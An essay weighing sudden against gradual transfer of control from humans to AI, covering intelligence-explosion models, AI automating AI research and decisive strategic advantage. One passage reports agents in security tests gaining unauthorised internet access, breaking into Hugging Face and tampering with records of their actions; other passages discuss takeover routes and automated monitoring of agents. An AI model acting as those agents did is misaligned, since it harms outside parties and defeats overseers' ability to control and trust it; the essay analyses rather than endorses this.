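# Sudden or Gradual: How Control Could Pass from Humans to Machines

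## What is supposed to shift, and what "sudden" and "gradual" mean

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine-driven change moves beyond human prediction or control. People who expect one usually describe a single event. In their account, machines remain tools for a long time, until one can design a better machine, which designs a better one still, and before long humans no longer make the important decisions.

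In the other picture, control passes gradually, with no such date. A firm lets software screen its job applicants, a ministry lets software draft rules, and each step makes sense on its own. People come to depend on the machines, and machines make and spread more of the culture, until humans keep their offices and titles but decide very little. Some who hold this view think the change is already well advanced.

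The sudden and gradual pictures both concern control, meaning the ability to decide an outcome and to change that decision later. They conflict in substance on some points, but a fair part of the disagreement comes from vague terms, and "singularity" is the vaguest.

### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. The earliest known use of the word for human history comes from a second-hand account of a conversation with John von Neumann, a mathematician and one of the founders of computing. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled it in a memoir, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). The conversation was about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know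 them, could not continue".

The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and he gives no date for the conversation, so it is hard to know whether von Neumann chose the word. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines. It combines acceleration with a limit on how long the present way of life can last, and later writers took these ideas in different directions. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature and found three main groups among them. One of the nine defines the singularity as the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow.

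In an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which design better ones still. This process is called recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers treats an intelligence explosion as the core sense of "singularity" in *The Singularity* (2010). The definition doesn't specify a speed, although the word "explosion" suggests a fast one. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion, through better software, better chip technology and more chip production. Each cycle of the software loop takes as long as training a new model, and each cycle of the production loop takes as long as building a chip factory.

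Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularized the term "singularity", meant something else by it. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) describes it as "a point where our old models must be discarded", beyond which prediction fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, stated the strong form of this claim in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level. This claim is more about forecasters than about machines, and it has a gap, because a spectator who can't foresee any of Deep Blue's moves can still sensibly bet on it to win.

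The last sense is a steep stretch of an accelerating curve. The idea is older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output in 1904 and went on to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected growth rates that would still be finite but "so steep as to appear essentially vertical" before the middle of this century. His *Reinventing humanity* (2006) calls the singularity "a future period", which implies that people could be in it without having noticed it start. Several technology executives who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun seem to have meant something like this.

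"Steep" growth can be exponential or faster than exponential. Let X be the level of technology, growing at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly past progress feeds new progress. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, so X doubles at equal intervals and never reaches infinity. No point on an exponential curve differs in kind from any other. Kurzweil speaks of a "knee" where the trend becomes noticeable, but its position depends on the scale of the vertical axis. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a definite date. Sandberg doesn't take that date literally. Such a model can fit growth now and in the near future but stop applying before X reaches infinity.

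People often conflate the three senses, although their strong versions contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who describes the year 2099 by extending the trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. That person denies the horizon by making predictions beyond it, and denies the explosion by assuming the trend continues when smarter machines ought to have broken it. The three senses concern what machines can do, what forecasters can know and how fast technology moves. None of them is about control, so it takes further argument to conclude that humans no longer decide.

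### Six quantities in one hospital

At least six things can change when machines take over a task, and they needn't change together. For example, a hypothetical hospital might read 400 scans a day, employ twelve radiologists, and gradually hand the reading to a machine.

Capability is what the machine can do, whether or not anyone uses it. In the first year, an overnight update from the supplier cuts the machine's error rate on the hospital's test set of old scans from 9 percent to 3, which is lower than the error rate of the hospital's own doctors. Capability has jumped, but nothing on the wards is different the next morning.

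Adoption, the share of the work the machine does, grows over five years. The hospital starts by using the machine for chest X-rays at night, when no radiologist is in the building. It adds fractures the year after, and by the end the machine gives the first reading of every scan.

Dependence is how much the hospital would lose if someone withdrew the machine, given its remaining alternatives. It stays low for some years despite heavy use, because the twelve doctors could take the work back, though a queue would form. Then some of them retire and the hospital doesn't replace them. The training scheme closes because trainees have no cases to learn on. By the eighth year, the remaining doctors could read perhaps a quarter of the day's scans. Dependence has kept rising even though adoption has been flat since year five.

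Control is harder to see. A consultant signs every report in year eight, just as she did in year one. But in year one she studied the scan before opening the machine's finding, and now she has forty seconds for each report.

Reversibility is how easily and quickly the hospital could go back. It differs from dependence. A hospital that would be helpless for a day without the machine, but could hire agency doctors within a week, is dependent but can still go back easily. In year two this hospital could cancel the contract at a month's notice, but in year eight it would have to train radiologists, which takes years, and the people who used to teach them have left. Leaving is now harder than entering was, a state called lock-in. A point of no return is the later moment after which humans can no longer recover control at all, whether or not anyone notices.

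People can recognize a gradual shift suddenly. The hospital's board sees excellent turnaround times. Then, in year nine, the service fails for six hours and the emergency department sends ambulances elsewhere. Everyone who was there will remember the change as sudden, because the board learned in one morning what had been going on for eight years.

A claim that control passed suddenly or gradually is incomplete until it names the quantity that changed. "The handover was gradual" is true of adoption, false of capability, and badly wrong about recognition. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and still argue for a long time about whether the handover was gradual.

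Sandberg builds a simple model of the gap between capability and recognition from a sketch by Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises in a straight line, a + bt, where t is time. People struggle to distinguish between machines much less intelligent than themselves, so the intelligence they perceive might grow like the exponential of that line. They see almost no progress for years and then a surge as the machines near human level, even though the machines have improved at a constant rate. The exponential is only illustrative, but the model shows that surprise is weak evidence of a jump in capability and, by the same reasoning, that a lack of surprise is weak evidence that little has changed.

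A claim that a shift is sudden or gradual also needs to specify a scale. Sandberg distinguishes local singularities, in which one system or a small group pulls ahead, from global ones that involve the whole economy. Suppose a thousand hospitals each switch to machine reading over a single weekend, but the weekends are spread across ten years. The change is sudden at each hospital but gradual across the country.

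### Who may decide, and whose judgement settles it

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority. In these terms, the consultant who signs in forty seconds has formal authority, while the machine has real authority. Similarly, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions send up.

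Their model has a boss and a subordinate choosing a project. The boss learns which project is best with probability E, and a higher E takes more effort. The subordinate learns it with probability e. If the boss knows, she picks what she prefers. If she doesn't and he does, she approves his proposal, because her own choice would probably be worse. His judgement therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − E)e.

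The share of cases settled by the machine's judgement can grow a lot while the rule about who decides stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital consultant at first forms her own view of 80 percent of scans, and the machine has a usable finding on half of them. The machine's judgement then settles 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent of cases. If she later forms her own view of 10 percent, and the machine has a finding on 95 percent, its judgement settles 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent.

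The model also explains why the boss stops checking. Let B be what the best choice is worth to her, and α the fraction of B she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Her gain from a little more checking is then (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.9, the gain falls from 55 percent of B when e is 0.5 to under 15 percent when e is 0.95, so she has less reason to check a better adviser. Real authority can therefore pass to a subordinate even if the boss isn't lazy and the subordinate isn't ambitious. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency have the same effect, as when a consultant with more scans and less time approves more of them unread.

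Only the boss's side of the model carries over to machines without further argument. The subordinate in the model has a stake of his own and works harder when the boss interferes less, but scan-reading software doesn't put in more effort because a doctor leaves it alone. The boss's side doesn't depend on that assumption about the subordinate, and it is the side that matters at the hospital.

Another case in the paper ties control to reversibility. A boss delegates a decision but can take it back at a cost c, so she overrules only when more than c is at stake. As c rises, she loses control of small matters first, then of larger ones. Once c exceeds anything that could be at stake, she still has the right to overrule but never has reason to use it.

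This makes real authority hard to measure. A consultant who almost never overrules the machine may be checking the scans closely and agreeing, or she may not be checking them, and the override rate would be the same. The hospital could find out which by having her read a sample of scans before she sees the machine's finding, or by inserting known errors and counting how many she catches.

### Jumps and fast climbs

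"Sudden" has a second ambiguity, even once the quantity is specified. It can mean that a change is discontinuous (a jump) or that it is fast. An overnight rise in the machine's share of first readings from 5 to 95 percent would be a discontinuity. If the same rise took two years and followed the usual S-shaped curve, the share would grow by at most about six percentage points in any month, and a monthly chart would show no break. The change would still be fast, since two years is less time than it takes to train a radiologist. A discontinuity can also be trivial, as when an overnight update cuts the error rate from 3.1 to 3.0 percent.

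A process can be smooth and still very fast. Chalmers quotes an example from the singularity literature, an argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996 and later disowned. It starts from the premise that computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work. Once machines as able as humans do the research, the first doubling takes two years, but the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four, so speed would go to infinity in four years, with the same rule holding throughout. The first doubling takes up half of that time. Chalmers points out that physical limits would stop the process short of infinity, but the pattern of ever-shorter doublings doesn't depend on the last few steps.

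Chalmers's argument requires much less speed. In it, machines pass from human level to beyond it, and then far beyond it, with each step coming "soon after" the one before. By "soon after" he means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. An intelligence explosion in his sense could therefore take longer than the hospital took to lose its radiologists. Whether a given pace counts as fast depends on who has to respond. A software company can go through several product cycles in the two years a legislature may need to pass one bill.

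### What each view asks people to do

If control will pass in a single event, people have to prepare before it happens, because they may have no chance to correct a mistake afterwards. They have to decide in advance who may switch a system off and on what evidence, test the safeguards, and put them in place early. If control is drifting, no single event will prompt anyone to act, so people have to measure the drift and set limits along the way. The hospital, for example, could require a minimum number of doctors who can read scans unaided, have them regularly read a sample without the machine, and have the whole department work with the machine turned off one day a year.

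Each approach works badly for the other kind of change. A board that waits for the day of the handover will wait through all nine years of a gradual shift. Monthly figures work well for tracking drift, but an overnight update may make last month's chart obsolete while the board is still relying on it.

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest mostly on beliefs about how technology changes over the long run, and much less on technical facts about the machines. They are probably right about forecasts decades ahead, but their claim is less true of the present state of any one institution. In year four, the hospital could have roughly measured its dependence by turning the machine off for a morning and counting the scans still unread at noon.

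## The case for a single turning point

The argument that control would shift in a single event has four steps. First, machines come to match people at designing machines. Second, each generation of machines designs a better one. Third, the returns to this work don't fall fast enough to stop the cycle. The fourth step, the only one about control, is that whoever ends up far ahead in capability, whether a company, a state or a machine acting for itself, can turn that lead into power over everyone else.

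### Good, Vinge and Chalmers on the loop

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. A weaker machine makes human engineers faster, but progress still depends on how fast they work. Once the machine is the better engineer, progress no longer depends on their speed, which is why Good expected an "intelligence explosion" and not merely quicker progress.

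Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So even in this first version of the argument, control is a separate condition that the machine's intelligence doesn't guarantee.

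Vinge (1993) turned the argument into a forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years passed in 2023 and the human era had not ended. That counts against Vinge's date, but less against his reason for expecting a break. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can try out actions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to do this faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. The comparison makes a large change in pace plausible, but it is a poor guide to timing, since the human advantage took a very long time to show.

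The loop also has to repeat. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left this implicit. The argument is the same whether a system edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch.

Chalmers supplied premises for each stage. His equivalence premise is that machines will reach human level, both because the brain is a physical system that people could in principle emulate and because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it too. The extension premise is that people can improve the method that produced human-level AI, as they can improve a program or a training procedure, and so go beyond human level. The amplification premise is that a machine beyond human level can build one better than itself, and so on, up to machines as far above humans as humans are above mice. All of this holds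 only "absent defeaters", which include disasters, a loss of interest, and people deliberately preventing the work. An effective treaty against building such machines would therefore not refute his argument.

Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent better than its designers can build a successor 10 percent better than itself, and each successor can do the same, the series has no upper limit. If each gain is only half the size of the one before (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), the series levels off about 21 percent above where it began, even though every machine designs a better one.

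Chalmers thought that denying proportionality was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. In his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he expressed mild disappointment that none of them had focused on it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), Thorstad later argued that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom defends them successfully.

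### When a loop speeds up and when it fades

The disagreement about proportionality comes down to the size of an exponent. Let A be capability, and suppose it grows according to

dA/dt = kA^p

This is the growth law given earlier for technology in general, with k and p in place of g and φ. A grows exponentially when p is 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when p is above 1. When p is below 1, the proportional growth rate, kA^(p−1), falls as A rises, so the loop weakens.

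If A starts at 1 and k = 1, the solution is A = (1 + (1−p)t)^(1/(1−p)), or e^t when p is exactly 1. For p = 2 this simplifies to 1/(1−t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| p = 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| p = 2 | 2.0 | 10 | 100 |

Halfway to the critical date, the fastest of these curves is less than 30 percent above the slowest, a difference that a rough measure of capability could easily miss. By 99 percent of the way there, it is about 45 times as high. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, which is about 41 percent longer when p is 0.5 and half as long when p is 2.

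People who fitted a similar curve to world population got a date that proved wrong, so the infinite value is not a forecast. But the equation does expose a gap in Good's claim that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or some scarce input limits the work, machines can go on designing better machines forever while progress slows.

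The exponent can also change over time, which makes it hard to say when the turn happens. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next development cycle. In this model, the number need not cross 1 at human-level ability or any other particular level, and it can do so before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be rapid while the number stays below 1. The single turning point, if there is one, might therefore pass unnoticed, before the most dramatic progress.

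### Putting a number on the exponent

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent recent attempt to judge whether the loop would speed up. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI. They also include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are trying to automate AI research.

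The argument starts from an equation that economists use for innovation, dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ, where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how fast good ideas get harder to find. As long as the researchers are human, E grows slowly. If AI does all the research, however, better software means more or better researchers, and E rises in proportion to A. The equation then becomes the simple growth law dA/dt ∝ A^p, with p = λ − β + 1, which is above 1 whenever the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

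Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the underlying figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p is 1.39 and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. On these figures, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today about 17 months after full automation.

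Continuing the same sum gives infinitely many doublings by about 19 months, only two months later. The equation clearly no longer applies by then, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. The calculation has a problem even before then, because the ninth doubling would take about two weeks, while a large training run can now take three months or more. It therefore works only if most of the gains come without retraining a model from the beginning, for instance through repeated improvements to an existing model.

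The uncertainty in r matters more than the date. In two of the three subfields, the 90 percent interval for r reaches below 1, to 0.38 in one and 0.73 in the other. At r = 0.73, with β unchanged, each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the last, leading to a long slowdown instead of an explosion. The historical figures may also be too high, because computing power grew alongside research labour, and some of the gains credited to better software may have come from bigger computers. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

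A sharp turn is plausible because full automation would add so many researchers at once. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for a run of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, Chan and colleagues estimate 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as present systems do.

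The argument then depends on automation being full. If a tenth of the work still needs people and they get no faster, the whole process can't go more than ten times faster, however many machines do the rest. Computing power might be the scarcer input in any case, since researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow that way.

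Partial automation can also produce a temporary spurt of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes, where the total computing required is the sum of what each requires and AI helps to improve only one. If both require the same amount at the start, reducing one to zero only halves the total. Progress would look explosive for a while, then stop at a factor of two until AI also started improving the other process.

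### How much AI research AI does in 2026

Most of the available figures are self-reported by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

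Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they got about four times as much done with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues note that a survey of technical workers by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

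AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. The model it tested in May 2025 achieved about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

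AI models' ability to judge what to try next is more doubtful. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had chosen badly and gone off course, and asked its models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. On this evidence, an AI adviser would be useful in Anthropic's laboratories but wouldn't yet replace the people who set the direction.

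A newer measure appeared in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. AI at least collaborated in more than 90 percent of the work, and it never operated without people. Anthropic compiled the figures from internal records, including messages between staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company admits that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

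None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Speeding up staff doesn't speed up progress equally if they then have to wait for computers or for one another, and Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. In the spring, the company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that overall progress would double once AI made researchers' own work about five times faster. If that is right, a fourfold gain would already be most of the fivefold gain needed, which is one reason to doubt that the gain was really fourfold.

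Capability scores are inconclusive evidence for a single turning point. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's trend line shows either a 1.86-fold or a 4.28-fold acceleration around Mythos Preview, depending on which earlier model marks the break. A jump at one release is also weaker evidence than a faster pace sustained over several.

Cunningham and colleagues turn the question round and ask how large the gain would have to be. They measure capability on an index of benchmark scores compiled by the research group Epoch AI. For acceleration to sustain itself, an increase in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a given result takes, has to lead to an even larger one. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

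- Efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so 1 percent more effort brings about 1 percent more efficiency.
- Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points of capability.
- Each point of capability adds some percentage to research effort, and this percentage is the unknown.

The product exceeds 1 if each point adds more than about 15 percent to research effort. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made researchers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Spreading the fourfold gain over those 16 points gives about 9 percent per point. The loop would then have a little under 60 percent of the strength it needs.

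That answer is rough, and it has errors in both directions. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop is even weaker than estimated. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and recent points seem to be worth more than early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues also think that the threshold hasn't yet been reached and that newer systems are probably approaching it, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their view is hardly independent.

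### From a lead in capability to power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom added the political part of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and expects human fate to depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. Unlike gorillas, humans have the advantage of making the first move. The winner would gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

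The growth equation shows how a small lead could become that large. Suppose two laboratories follow the same curve, with one 0.05 time units behind the other. If p = 1, the leader is always about 5 percent more capable. If p = 2, the leader is 5 percent more capable at the start, 50 percent more capable at t = 0.9 and six times as capable at t = 0.99, even though the other laboratory is still only 0.05 time units behind. If p is below 1, the leader's percentage advantage shrinks over time.

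In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a single turning point on different grounds. They divide history into a "before", when no AI could overpower humanity if it tried, and an "after", when one could. Engineers can test their safety methods only on machines built before the turning point. They then have to rely on those methods for the first machine built after it, and if the methods fail, nobody will be in a position to try again. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

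This argument doesn't need p to be above 1. Capability could grow smoothly and slowly and still pass the level at which a machine would win, so the book's claim could hold even if the loop died out. The argument does assume that people can't learn enough about stronger machines from the failures of weaker ones. Events in July 2026 offer evidence for and against that assumption. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, working on security tests and supposedly isolated from one another, set up a message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Chan and colleagues treat the incident as a sign of how systems could escape containment. But people also survived this failure and could study it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that agents that don't escape permanently belong to the "before" by definition, but then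 nobody could identify the line between before and after until it had been crossed.

The argument is still weakest where it moves from capability to power. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of his book, includes the premise this step needs: an early superintelligence has the mental and physical means to bring any resource on earth, humans included, under its control. Good's definition requires far less. A machine can surpass any single person and still face billions of people with armies, laboratories and power switches. The political argument requires the higher standard in Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole".

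Domination is also harder than destruction. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require safety from every existing and future attack. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 but didn't come to rule the world. Its leaders had few bombs at first, and moral and political reasons not to use them for conquest. Any proposed route to domination needs materials and time. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* assesses what each route requires, how long someone would have to control the AI, and what could stop them. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological one needs a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer.

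Even a real intelligence explosion might not provide the rest. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow skills that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics, than in the broad skills needed to run an economy. Anthropic, which has an incentive to stress its technology's importance, concedes that machines building their successors wouldn't immediately change how industry or society works. More intelligence can't reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades or bring an election forward.

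The best reply is that a machine wouldn't need to do everything itself. Power already depends on people who obey, and Chan and colleagues argue that automating the work of the state would reduce how many people must cooperate for someone to seize power. A ruler with automated offices and weapons has fewer clerks and soldiers who might refuse. A machine could also start from inside an organization. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Automated monitors reviewed over a billion of their decisions that month, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to a human. This is a sensible way to handle such a volume, but it means that people learn what the agents do mostly through other software.

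This reply is persuasive about computer networks and about institutions that have already handed over much of their work. It is weaker where rivals, governments and defenders can use AI too. Chan and colleagues say the spread of capability could help preserve checks on power, and they cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. Defenders can plan around that gap at the present pace of progress. If progress were ten times as fast, a four-month gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

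## Objections to a sharp threshold

Many people who expect AI to change a great deal doubt that the change has a turning point. Some of their objections are about the shape of growth curves. Others are that the criteria for overtaking people, such as intelligence and self-improvement, come in degrees and in many kinds. The most developed objection is the economic argument that research tends to get harder as it goes on.

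### The view from an exponential curve

In July 2026, Elon Musk and Sam Altman both claimed that the singularity had arrived. Altman, who runs OpenAI, added that it was part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, responded to such claims by saying that from anywhere on an exponential curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". The feeling that we are at a critical point is therefore poor evidence that we are, because people would feel the same way anywhere on the curve.

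The arithmetic supports his claim. If a quantity doubles every year, it will be 1,024 times its present level in ten years, and it was about a thousandth of its present level ten years ago. Those ratios are the same in any year, so someone in 1990 had as much reason to feel on the brink of a sudden change as someone in 2026.

Seth's remark removes one piece of evidence for a turning point but doesn't rule one out. He thinks people could identify the singularity only in hindsight. His remark also applies only to exponential curves. On a curve that approaches infinity at a finite date, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so an observer with a record of doubling times can estimate where on the curve she is. Even a curve with no distinctive point can cross a level that matters for reasons unrelated to its shape. A river rising at a constant rate still reaches the top of the flood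 wall at a definite time.

Exponential growth may also be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and intelligence doubling every two years would take 20. Defenders of an explosion therefore usually have in mind a steeper curve that reaches infinity in a finite time, but such curves have a poor track record.

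### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Population models of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster's team assumed the opposite for humans. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster still. The team let the growth rate rise with the population N, in proportion to N^(1/k), and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. With t standing for the year, the best fit was

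N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, so N becomes infinite. This corresponds to an exponent p just above 2 in the growth law from the previous section. The formula's typical error was about 7 percent over nearly two thousand years of data. The paper claimed that the forecast had become more precise over the centuries, since Charlemagne could have used the same formula to predict the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. The exact day was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out that the day was von Foerster's 115th birthday.

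The table gives the formula's values for the start of each year beside rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years after publication, the formula's population figures were, if anything, too low. It gave 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4 billion. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula beat many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* shows population still ahead of the formula in 1994. Either way, the forecast looked good until about halfway to its 2026 doomsday.

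The growth rate showed much earlier that the formula was failing. According to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*, it peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. Under the formula, it should have kept climbing, to 3 percent a year by 1994, but the real figure that year was about half that. Doubling times are therefore a better test of whether AI is on such a curve than the level, which can look right for decades after the feedback has failed.

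The date was also less certain than the good fit suggested. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with a slightly different exponent, which reaches infinity around 2100, fits the population figures reasonably well too.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a survey for the research group AI Impacts, found that the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships once grew along a similar curve, which would have become infinite in the late 1860s. About a decade before then, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, roughly five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

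A defender of the sharp threshold can reply that population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) describes a loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people, until population growth slowed and the loop broke. AI could restore the loop by turning money directly into researchers. Companies have no obvious reason to want fewer machines as they get richer, so the cause that slowed population growth may not apply to them.

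Some other limit would eventually stop the growth, but it could go a long way first. If a loop of AI research doubled the quality of its software only five times before levelling off, the software would still be 32 times as good. Von Foerster's failed forecast is strong evidence against taking the infinite value literally, but weak evidence about how far growth goes before it slows.

### Blurred boundaries

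People who expect a turning point often tie it to a property that machines will acquire, such as self-awareness, superior intelligence or the power to improve themselves. Critics reply that machines acquire all of these by degrees, and that if so, no machine will be the first to cross a threshold. Milling machines were making parts for milling machines during the industrial revolution. Later, programmers used compilers, which turn code people write into instructions a processor can run, to compile the compilers themselves. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that a point where AI improves mainly through its own coding is "slowly arriving", but that people have used tools to make better tools since they worked with flint. Self-awareness is also hard to pin down, since even people often guess at their own motives after they have acted.

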